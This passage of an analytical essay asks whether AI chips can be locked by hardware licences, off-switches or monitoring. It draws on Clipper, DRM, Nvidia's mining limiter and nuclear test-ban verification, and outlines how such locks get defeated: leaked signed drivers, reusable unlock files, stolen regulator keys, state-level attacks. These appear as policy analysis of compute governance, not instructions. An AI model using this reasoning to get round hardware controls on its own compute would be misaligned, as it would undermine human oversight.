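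This was a design error. A 64-bit checksum, with 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible values, would have made the same evasion impractical. Blaze also did not have to extract any secrets from the hardware. He used the ordinary interface of a sample card the NSA had given him, and Skipjack stayed secret until the agency published it in 1998. Clipper is therefore poor evidence that owners can always extract a key from a chip, though so few of the chips were in use that not many people had much reason to try.

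NIST (1994), the federal agency that had issued the standard, responded to Blaze's findings by saying that the technology met its basic objective and that private users were free to adopt it or not. That freedom was a greater weakness than the checksum, because a criminal who wanted to avoid escrow could buy or download something else. In 1992 AT&T had announced a telephone scrambler with no escrow. The government persuaded the company to switch to Clipper, and AT&T recalled the earlier models. Officials could not get software recalled in this way. PGP, a free program that the American programmer Philip Zimmermann had released in 1991, did not scramble telephone calls, but it gave anyone with a computer strong encryption for messages and files, and no agency held copies of its keys.

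Blaze writes that his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that key escrow would probably have failed even with a sound mechanism. Kehl and colleagues place the collapse just after he discovered the flaw, which suggests that the flaw caused it, but Blaze's account is credible partly because it makes his own work less important. Software could increasingly encrypt data at almost no cost, while Clipper again required expensive hardware. AT&T's Clipper telephones cost more than $1,000 each, and no other company brought out a full product. Critics also distrusted a secret cipher from an intelligence agency, and pointed out that a database of everyone's keys would attract spies and thieves.

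Technology and politics are hard to separate in Clipper's case. The short checksum was a technical flaw that engineers could have repaired, but no redesign could have undone the technical development of free encryption software. The high price and the distrust came from the decision to use special hardware and a secret design, and from the lack of any law requiring people to accept them. A compulsory scheme would have met the objection about ordinary users, though their computers could still have run PGP.

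The government also restricted exports of strong encryption, treating it as a munition. Vermeer judges that these controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, but that motivated users, probably the ones the security agencies feared most, obtained it anyway. Because of the controls, some technical standards included a deliberately weak option for export, and researchers were still finding related security holes in 2023.

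The police managed without key escrow for at least a decade. Blaze reports that in 2010 investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 American wiretap cases, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. The unencrypted text, or the key, was usually available on some general-purpose computer that they could search or break into. An owner's control over such a machine is far from complete, and attackers can exploit the machine too.

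### Doctorow on general-purpose computers

The best-known statement of the general argument is *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk by the novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow to a hackers' congress in Berlin. Doctorow (2011) tries to explain why sensible legislators keep passing unworkable rules for computers. He argues that they rely on rules of thumb. One is that a complicated product with a particular purpose can lose a feature and remain what it was, as a car without a hands-free telephone is still a car. In his account, legislators also understand that some simple things are too general to restrict in this way, which is why nobody asks for a wheel that bank robbers can't use, even though robbers escape on wheels.

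Doctorow says that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except those that somebody dislikes or the law prohibits. In this respect computers behave like wheels, but they look like cars, and someone who thinks of each program as a feature may reasonably ask for a machine without the copying feature. The appliances that manufacturers sell as limited are complete computers with added software that stops their owners from installing programs, seeing which ones are running or shutting them down. Doctorow calls this software spyware. His main example is the software that Sony put on six million music CDs. It detected attempts to read the music files, stopped them, and hid itself from the computer's owner.

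Doctorow objected to such controls on practical and moral grounds. He argued that they do not stop copying, because experts remove them and pass on the result. Copy protection on floppy disks annoyed paying customers, who could not make backups, but did not stop pirates. His moral objection was that people increasingly live inside and depend on computers, from cars to hearing aids, and need to be able to inspect and overrule them. He expected copyright to be a minor early fight, with much stronger interests later asking for the same controls. He admitted that some future programs would frighten him, but thought that banning them on general-purpose machines would be wholly ineffective.

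Doctorow objects both that locks fail and that they threaten freedom. A lock that could restrain no owner would not threaten anyone's freedom, so he must mean that locks restrain ordinary people but fail against skilled ones. That is plausible for films, where one skilled person can supply copies to everyone else. It doesn't settle what happens when each user has to break the lock on their own machine and keep it broken through later updates. Game consoles and streaming services have had partial success under those conditions.

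### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Ten years later Nvidia tried to sell something close to the machine that Doctorow had called impossible. Its graphics cards draw the images in computer games, but owners can program them for other work, including mining cryptocurrency. Miners earn coins by making huge numbers of guesses at the solution to a mathematical puzzle, and the number of guesses per second is called the hash rate. By early 2021 miners were buying so many cards that gamers could hardly find any. Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that its new RTX 3060 would recognise the mining method of Ethereum, then the main currency mined on graphics cards, and cut the hash rate by about half, while running all other programs at full speed. Nvidia would sell miners a separate product that could not display graphics.

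Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* quotes Nvidia's head of communications, Bryan Del Rizzo, who said that a "secure handshake" between the driver (the program a computer uses to operate the card), the chip and the card's built-in software prevented anyone from removing the limit on cryptocurrency mining. Less than three weeks after the card went on sale on 25 February, Nvidia itself released a test driver for developers that lacked part of the limiter. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains why the company could not undo the mistake. The driver carried Nvidia's genuine digital signature, so the cards accepted it without anyone having to break any cryptography. It also had no expiry date, and too many people already had copies.

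Some of the protection survived because the cards also checked for other signs of mining, such as a missing monitor or the narrow connection that miners use to attach many cards to one computer. Smith (2021) reports in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that in April Nvidia changed the cards it was about to ship so that they would work only with a newer driver, but it could not do the same for those already sold. From late May it extended the limit to newly made cards of three more powerful models. Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that these cards would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate".

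This second attempt lasted longer. Miners first found software that recovered about 70 per cent of the full rate, and others mined Ethereum together with a second currency to use the rest of the card's capacity. In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that serves miners, released a program that fully removed the limit on at least some cards. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reports that the powerful RTX 3080 Ti now made 117 million guesses a second, where it had made between 85 and 88 million before. A few owners of other cards saw no improvement. Nvidia had put a revised limiter in two models introduced in 2022, but NiceHash soon recovered 90 per cent of their speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

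Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia removed the limiter about a month later. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) adds that some other currencies could always be mined at full speed, because the limiter detected only Ethereum's method and a few closely related ones.

The closest precedent for the proposed limits on AI chips is Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining. Nvidia, which also makes AI chips, tried to restrict one use of a programmable processor through its driver, chip and built-in software, and a single program eventually removed most of the restriction for anyone who downloaded it. But the limit held back mining on the later cards for about a year, and it was still partly in force a few months before Ethereum mining ended. A temporary restriction can be worth having if the activity it restricts is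 profitable only for a while. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned about five dollars a day. A government or a large company might gain far more from unlocking thousands of AI accelerators, which would justify a much greater effort by both the attacker and the manufacturer.

### Recognising programs and measuring computation

Nvidia's limiter failed to detect currencies it was not built to recognise. Computer scientists can prove that no improvement would have made it perfect. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any input-output behaviour that some programs have and others do not, showing that no checker can always tell which programs have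 it.

The proof is short. Suppose that a perfect checker could tell whether any given program computes Ethereum's mining function. Take any program P and input x, and write a new program Q that does the following:

1. Run P on x and throw away the result.
2. Compute the mining function on whatever input the user supplies.

Q reaches the second instruction only if P finishes on x. The checker's result for Q would therefore show whether P finishes, and Turing proved that no program can determine this in every case. So the perfect checker cannot exist. The same argument applies to copying films, training an AI model or any other task.

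The theorem supports Doctorow, but it rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. Antivirus programs make mistakes and are still useful. The theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory, whereas a real computer has fixed memory and its owner wants results within months. And it doesn't show how much work it takes to disguise a particular program, or how much slower the disguised version runs. If a disguise made AI training ten times as expensive, an imperfect detector might be good enough.

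A manufacturer can also avoid the problem by allowing only programs that it has approved and signed. The device then only has to check a signature, which is easy, and doesn't have to analyze what the program does. Doctorow's appliances work this way. However, the owner no longer has a general-purpose computer. The problem can also return if an approved program runs code that the manufacturer hasn't approved. A web browser runs whatever scripts a page contains, and the standard software for AI research runs whatever its user writes.

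Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it still works but nobody can understand it. With a perfect obfuscator, a studio could give customers a player program containing the key, and the customers would learn no more from its code than from watching it run. Boaz Barak and six co-authors proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can do this for every program.

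Barak and his co-authors based their proof on two programs. The first outputs a secret number if it receives the right password, and zero otherwise. The second takes a program as its input, runs it on that password, and reports whether the secret number comes out. Someone who can only submit inputs to the two programs has almost no chance of guessing the password, and so cannot tell the first program from one that always outputs zero. If they had the code, they could feed the first program to the second and find out at once. Scrambling the code does not prevent this, because the scrambled program must still behave the same way. Barak and his co-authors then combined the two into a single program with the same property.

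These programs were designed only to defeat obfuscators, so the result does not show that every hidden key can be found. Cryptographers have since pursued a weaker kind of obfuscation, which makes it impossible in practice to tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that are the same size and do the same thing. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build it from well-studied assumptions, though their method was far too slow for everyday use. The 2001 theorem also applies to an owner who has all of the code, not to one whose chip keeps its key and some of its code in protected hardware. Better obfuscation would help manufacturers, but owners could also use it to disguise forbidden programs from a checker.

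Neither theorem prevents anyone from measuring how much a machine computes. To find out whether a program takes more than a million steps, one can run it for a million steps and see whether it has stopped. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100 chips shared a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so each performed 10<sup>21</sup>. A counter that stopped a chip at that number would not need to detect whether the chip was training a model, forecasting the weather or rendering a game.

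This makes limits on the amount of computing much easier to define than limits on its purpose, but most proposed rules need some of both. To enforce a limit on the size of a training run, someone must establish which chips worked on the same run, and which of their operations were training rather than answering users' questions. The counter is also on a chip the owner possesses, and an owner who wants to exceed the limit has as much reason to tamper with it as Johansen had to look for the keys in a DVD player.

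## The view that AI chips can be restricted where films and ciphers could not

Advocates of hardware controls mostly accept that a skilled owner could unlock an AI chip, but they argue that this would do much less damage than unlocking a film. Nobody can copy an unlocked chip as they could a film, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that a thief who wants confidential data might need to break into only one device, while an owner who wants to escape a licensing rule might have to modify thousands or millions.

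The proposal took shape in January 2024 in *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, and a RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. Both suggested that AI chips should need a renewable digital licence to operate. The immediate aim was to enforce export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers were getting round the rules. Under the proposal, a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. CNAS hoped that licensing would also reduce the need for sweeping export bans, which hurt American chip companies, and might later help to enforce international agreements on AI training.

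### Licences and sealed enclosures

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple version that a manufacturer could deliver by updating a chip's firmware, the built-in software that operates it. A licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. It works as follows:

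1. The regulator signs the licence with a private key, which it keeps secret.
2. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. It also checks that the licence is meant for this chip and is new.
3. The chip records the licence number in memory that the owner cannot easily change, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

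Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, it would last

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) = 5.9 × 10<sup>5</sup> seconds,

or just under a week. The chip only has to count, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle, and Petrie expected the scheme to be simpler to build than Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. But a regulator could not use it to allow one kind of work and forbid another on the same chip.

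Other designs try to control what a whole cluster does. Kulp and colleagues proposed fixed sets, groups of chips that can exchange data quickly only with each other, so that a buyer could not combine many small purchases into one large cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining fixed sets with licences and limits on FLOP so that governments could halt large training runs worldwide.

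*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor all the data and instructions going in and out. These processors could exchange authenticated messages and add up the computation of an entire training run without revealing the model to outsiders. The processors would block any chip that missed a firmware update, due perhaps every three months. If someone opened the enclosure, sensors would trigger a response that erased the chip's secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses.

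Much of this technology does not exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated the feasibility of 20 mechanisms and put counting operations on the chip among those that still need research. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the firmware.

### Why AI chips might be easier to control

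DVD players had millions of anonymous owners. By contrast, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, count only a handful of frontier AI developers, who typically train their systems on more than 100,000 H100s. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so restricting them would leave nearly all other computing unaffected. With so few owners, someone is also less likely to publish a way around the restrictions, but each owner has far more money and expertise than the three people who wrote DeCSS.

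The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print their circuits. The chips need a special fast memory that is difficult to make and comes mainly from a few companies, including Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. CNAS therefore thinks a few allied countries could ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip has the lock. This is a strong reply to anyone who cites the Clipper chip, because nobody can make a competitive AI chip at home the way one programmer wrote PGP.

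AI chips also become obsolete faster than films. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. A manufacturer could repair a broken lock in the next generation, and the unlocked chips would gradually lose their value. Owners also want continued support. Petrie suggests that manufacturers could require owners to install the licensing firmware to keep a chip's warranty, and that the government could require it for permission to buy more chips.

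Inspectors could never have searched millions of living rooms for altered DVD players, but tens of thousands of AI chips fill a large building. CNAS proposes making the chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to open them leaves a permanent mark. Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If an owner had altered one chip in a hundred, a random sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip with a probability of

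1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> = 95 per cent.

An owner who needs thousands of altered chips therefore has trouble hiding them if inspectors can get in and recognise the marks. A break that works entirely through software might leave no marks.

### The cost of unlocking 32,000 chips

On the same assumptions as the earlier example, 32,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about 90 days. Suppose that their owner first has to spend a sum F on finding a way round the lock, and then a sum c on each chip. The bill for N chips is

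F + N × c.

In the table, F is $10 million. All the costs are invented because, as Petrie and Aarne admit, the cost of an attack per device is difficult to estimate.

| Cost per chip | First 32,000 chips | Another 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $13.2 million | $3.2 million |
| $1,000 | $42 million | $32 million |
| $10,000 | $330 million | $320 million |
| Almost nothing | $10 million | almost nothing |

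At $30,000 each, the 32,000 chips would cost $960 million. A bypass at $1,000 per chip would add only about 3 per cent, which would hardly deter anyone who could afford the cluster. At $10,000 it would add a third. Failed attempts could matter more than the price of the work. If one chip in five did not survive the bypass, the owner would need 40,000 chips and would destroy $240 million worth of them. If 100 technicians each unlocked one chip a day, the work would take 320 working days, during which any of them could reveal the scheme.

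The last row of the table describes a reusable break, such as a firmware change that anyone can install or a key that works on every chip. Petrie warns that attackers could indefinitely exploit a single signed firmware version with a security hole on any chip that still accepts it. This resembles Nvidia's accidental release of a driver without the mining limiter. If someone stole a regulator's key, the result would be even worse, because the thief could issue valid licences for every chip. Petrie and Aarne also warn that if an enclosure protects a chip by encrypting the firmware it needs, one rogue employee of the manufacturer could unlock all the devices by leaking that firmware.

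The argument that AI chips can be restricted because hardware can't be copied holds only if a method for breaking one chip can't be reused on others. If a file that unlocks every chip is circulating, someone who owns 32,000 chips is in much the same position as someone who owned a DVD player after DeCSS was released.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a design intended to rule out such a file. Thousands of small circuits are spread across the chip, each controlling an essential function, such as routing data. Each circuit generates a fresh random number and stops working unless it receives a licence signed for that number, so old licences can't be reused. An attacker would have to disable most of these circuits on every chip without damaging the parts they control. A circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use 400 million, or half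 a per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

The circuits in the main design store only a public key. Unlike the keys inside a DVD player, this key would be useless to an owner who extracted it, because it cannot create a licence. The private key remains a weak point because it is the same for many chips. Petrie proposes splitting control of it among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys limit the damage from a theft only if the regulator stores them separately. An attacker could also reuse a flaw in the circuit design across many chips, so Petrie recommends putting several different designs on each chip.

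Compulsory updates can fix a security flaw on chips whose locks still work, but the owner of a fully unlocked chip can ignore them. Unlike an AACS player, which needed updates to play new films, an unlocked AI chip can keep training models without anything new from its manufacturer, though its owner may not get repairs or better software.

### States with their own laboratories

The owner of the chips may be a government with expert engineers and laboratories. CNAS acknowledges that security features on commercial chips are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably defeat even the best enclosures available today. A state that openly abandoned an agreement could assign thousands of experts to break the protections, then apply their method to all its chips.

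They reply that an imperfect lock is enough if it makes cheating not worthwhile for most violators, and that a state cheating in secret must also hide the work from inspectors, foreign spies and its own whistleblowers. They cite Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in rigging cars to pass emissions tests. That fraud came to light, but only after years of success, so the example also partly undercuts their point. Ansari likewise argues for tamper-evidence as the standard, by analogy with the inspection of nuclear material. These arguments answer the objection about secret cheating, but if a state breaks the rules openly, the lock can only delay it and alert others.

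Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more doubtful, although Kulp led the RAND paper that helped start the discussion. When the same chip runs the AI and checks it, better security can mean delaying or redesigning a commercial product. They expect these checks to have flaws that nobody can repair unless there is a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. They suggest separate hardware for verification, so that its designers can concentrate on security.

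A state might also weaken the lock while helping to design or manufacture it. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, find that no single technique sufficiently protects against tampering during production, and that the concentration of the supply chain makes chips' integrity harder to verify. The same concentration that would help allied governments install a lock therefore gives other countries a reason to distrust it.

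### Chips without the lock

New locking hardware would not restrict chips already in use. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) also reports that the United States has allowed case-by-case exports of Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, to China since January 2026. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build the new hardware into all the leading designs, or 3.7 to 7.9 years including the time for older chips to become obsolete. They suggest firmware updates and replacement network cards as quicker but less secure measures.

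They also expect growth to make old chips less important. The total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year, and if that continued, today's stock would be only about 8 per cent of the total after three years. This is a good reply if the aim is to stop a rival from keeping up with the frontier, but it does not help enforce a fixed limit, because 32,000 old H100s can still perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days however many newer chips exist. More efficient training makes the problem worse. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 export-restricted H800 chips in 56 days. At $1,000 each, unlocking that many chips would cost only about $2 million, plus the cost of finding the method.

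Countries can also make their own chips. Huawei already sells AI accelerators, and Chinese manufacturers are trying to catch up with TSMC. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state able to produce chips could gradually leave an agreement by making them without the lock. They also say some computing power will always escape such controls, so intelligence agencies would still have to look for it. They propose that an international body monitor chip factories and register powerful chips. Ansari thinks time may run out, because on-chip controls could take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely, and chip production may be less concentrated by then.

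### Who could switch the chips off

A lock that can stop chips from working is also a target for sabotage. Petrie points out that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the licensing keys would permanently disable the chips. Petrie and Aarne add that a government could hide a flaw in the lock and later use it to shut down a rival's chips or introduce subtle errors into their work. They compare this with Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment.

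The proponents would keep backup keys in several places and make each licence last for days, so a broken connection would not stop work immediately. Petrie and colleagues would publish the designs, keep the self-destruct mechanism separate so nobody could trigger it remotely, and require several major states to approve any rule change. States could also use the hardware only to verify what a chip had done, without any power to stop it.

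Some of these protections work against each other. A longer licence protects an honest user from interruptions but gives the owner of a smuggled chip more time to use it. If every regulator has to sign each licence, a thief has to steal all their keys, but any one regulator can shut down the chips by refusing to sign. In an earlier paper, Petrie suggests requiring only a fraction of the signatures, such as two-thirds. With nine regulators, a thief would then need six keys, and four regulators could stop the chips. Governments would still have to agree on who the regulators should be.

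American lawmakers have so far concentrated on a less drastic measure, tracking where chips are. In November 2026, Congress was considering including the Chip Security Act, which concerns such tracking, in its annual defence bill. Even so, the US semiconductor industry's trade association called the act's requirements potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports, however, that Nvidia representatives had privately told one of the act's sponsors that the company could meet them.

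## The view that politics and the choice of goal decided the outcomes

Some writers think that differences in aim explain much of why bomb tests proved easier to detect than DVD players were to restrict. Tracking a chip, for example, is a more modest aim than stopping it from working. In their account, seismologists had an easier task than the film studios, and governments decided for political reasons how much uncertainty they would accept. Physics and hardware still matter, mainly because they determine how much access rivals have to request from each other.

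### Noticing a test and preventing a copy

The International Monitoring System detected all six North Korean nuclear tests but did not prevent any of them. If a film studio's copy protection had only recorded each copy without preventing it, the studio would have called it a failure.

Good detection did not bring the test ban treaty into force either. Ploughshares' *Bombers vs. verifiers*, written a month after the network had spotted a North Korean test, quotes the nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen, who expected the United States to ratify the treaty within a year. The United States still has not ratified it. Governments have had more success in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they used much more than sensors, including inspections of nuclear material, export controls and the nonproliferation treaty of 1968. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have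 nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave them up.

The film industry has also succeeded when it only wanted to trace a leak. Before the 2004 Academy Awards, studios sent voters copies of films with hidden marks that identified each recipient. When some of these films appeared on the internet, investigators used the marks to trace them to the actor Carmine Caridi, and the Academy expelled him. The method worked because the studios knew who had received each copy. It would not have identified someone who bought a disc in a shop, and it did not remove the films from the internet.

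But the nature of the harm explains much of the difference in goals. A government that learns of a nuclear test can still impose sanctions or resume its own testing, whereas a studio that learns who posted a film has already lost control of it. The studios aimed at prevention because their losses spread by copying. AI training resembles both cases, since a large run takes weeks, which gives monitors time to detect it, but produces a file that can be copied. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, points out in the essay *Proving the Negative* that monitors who find a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model have learned of it too late to prevent it.

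### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had narrowed much of their dispute over a complete test ban to the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. American and British negotiators wanted inspectors to visit some of the places where seismometers had recorded an ambiguous event. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, traces the original demand for 20 inspections a year to the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory. The table combines its account with Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

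| Date | Inspections a year the United States wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| July 1963 | 7 | none |

A misunderstanding made the last stage worse. The chief American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had talked informally and without an interpreter to a Soviet deputy foreign minister. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet side believed he had offered two to four inspections, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to Kennedy on 19 December 1962 to accept the offer. Dean maintained he had said eight to ten, and his aide confirmed it.

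A fifth of the unidentified events came to 20, so there were about 100 a year. If inspectors had chosen among them at random, their chance of visiting the site of a single hidden test would have been 3 per cent with three inspections, 7 per cent with seven and 20 per cent with twenty. With five hidden tests, their chance of visiting at least one site would have been 14, 31 and 68 per cent. These figures are rough, because inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events and might have found nothing even at the right site. Seven inspections were clearly better than three, but no calculation could establish that a 31 per cent risk of exposure would deter the Soviet Union and a 14 per cent risk would not. Daley therefore calls both numbers of inspections political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

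Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, but he needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have defeated it there, argued in April 1963 that only energetic testing in all environments could keep the United States ahead. More inspections would not have met that objection. Khrushchev worried instead about what inspectors would learn, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

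On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would allow no inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes the American envoy's telegram, which reported that there was no use arguing and that the envoys had instead offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three governments agreed to this ban within ten days. It left out underground tests, the only ones that required inspectors, and underground testing became routine.

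This episode is good evidence that politics decided whether there would be a complete ban. It also supports those who credit physical signals, because the treaty covered the environments each side could monitor from outside and left out the one it could not.

### Who decides what is adequate

The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* distinguishes monitoring, a technical capability, from verification, the judgment of whether that capability is good enough for a country's security. In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher (2003) examines how the United States approached verification in test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. Governments were divided internally as well as from each other, and a treaty needed a coalition that spanned those divisions. She finds that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy shaped the domestic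 debate in ways that hindered stable agreements.

The treaty that capped American and Soviet underground tests at 150 kilotons shows how politics could decide an outcome. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that the American arms control agency first recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow in 1974. His secretary of state then raised the figure to 150 because the secretary of defense insisted. Seismologists could easily have monitored any of the three limits from outside the testing country, so verification probably did not determine the choice.

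The Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990. Critics said that seismologists could not measure Soviet yields accurately enough, and the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Part of the problem was that the rock in Kazakhstan differs from the rock in Nevada. With the constants given earlier, someone using the Nevada formula would estimate a legal 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan at about 510 kilotons. Analysts knew they had to correct for this but disagreed about how much.

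Under the treaty, the two countries would exchange the true yields of some of their tests after ratification, which would have helped to settle the correction and reduce the doubts about measurement. Those doubts delayed the exchange, which did not take place until 1988 because the United States did not ratify. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that opponents of a test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to protect weapons development. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned against testing, but their technical point does not depend on anyone's motives. With the best correction, all the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected if none had exceeded the limit.

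Better monitoring would not have satisfied every opponent of the complete test ban, which the Senate rejected in 1999. Pierce Corden notes in an essay on the treaty that senators also wanted to know whether American weapons would remain reliable without tests.

Scientists can nevertheless narrow the dispute before politicians are ready to settle it. Console recounts in *The GSE Story* that the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War to work out how countries could share seismic data. They designed a network and tested it worldwide in 1984, again in the early 1990s, and a third time while diplomats were negotiating the complete ban. By then, Ringdal (1996) wrote, seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four detection methods, largely because of the group. The other three networks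 followed the seismic model.

The group's history counts against a purely political explanation, because the negotiators of the 1990s inherited a system that those in 1963 lacked. But building the system took two decades and steady support from governments that could not agree on a ban.

### The price of letting inspectors in

Khrushchev's fear of inspectors was an example of a more general problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states spend so much on weapons when an agreed limit could leave both sides better off. They argue that inspectors looking for forbidden weapons can also learn about the permitted ones and how to attack them, a problem they call the trade-off between transparency and security. In their view, fear of cheating alone is not enough of an explanation, because a state could open its territory until its rival was satisfied.

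Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. In each period, an attempt to arm has a probability λ of succeeding, and if it has not yet succeeded, the monitoring state has a probability τ of catching it. An agreement deters cheating if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

S is the value of avoiding an arms race or a war. G is the advantage of being newly armed over being caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the weight states give to the next period compared with the present one. The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose, because the agreement ends if the attempt is caught or if it succeeds and is revealed by its success. The right side is what that state can expect to gain.

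To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, suppose λ is 0.1, S is 5 and k is 0.5, ignoring the discount δ. The monitoring state then needs a 22 per cent chance of catching the attempt in each period if G is 20, and a 67 per cent chance if G is 40. Rivals therefore need much better monitoring for a weapon that could decide a war than for one that gives only a small advantage.

If satellites and spies can provide that level of monitoring, no inspectors are needed. Otherwise the state has to allow more access, but not so much that its rival would gain more from exploiting what it learns than from keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the access needed to deter cheating is no more than the state can safely give.

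Coe and Vaynman test this on several arms races, which account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open shipyard. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military models. Inspections might have helped, but the British feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies Britain had.

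For proponents of this view, Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest example of a trade-off that nobody could resolve. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had reportedly placed agents among the inspectors. Iraq obstructed visits to its palaces and security offices even after it had stopped its programmes. US officials took this as a sign that it was still hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

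In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, even though satellites could easily miss the missiles on their mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one factory that also made permitted missiles, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

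Coe and Vaynman think that domestic opposition to arms control results mostly from this trade-off. They argue that if each side could safely accept thorough inspections, it could satisfy the other side's hawks. This argument explains Khrushchev's position better than that of the Joint Chiefs, who wanted to keep testing. Their account of the 1987 treaty also allows for the influence of politics. Soviet leaders came to accept inspections partly because they decided that their generals were hiding incompetence, not vital secrets. The leaders now saw less danger in inspections, although the missiles and bases had not changed.

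### Missile silos and fermenters

Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later studied which features of a technology make this trade-off mild or severe. Their two variables are distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. A monitor has to get closer when the uses look alike, and getting closer exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

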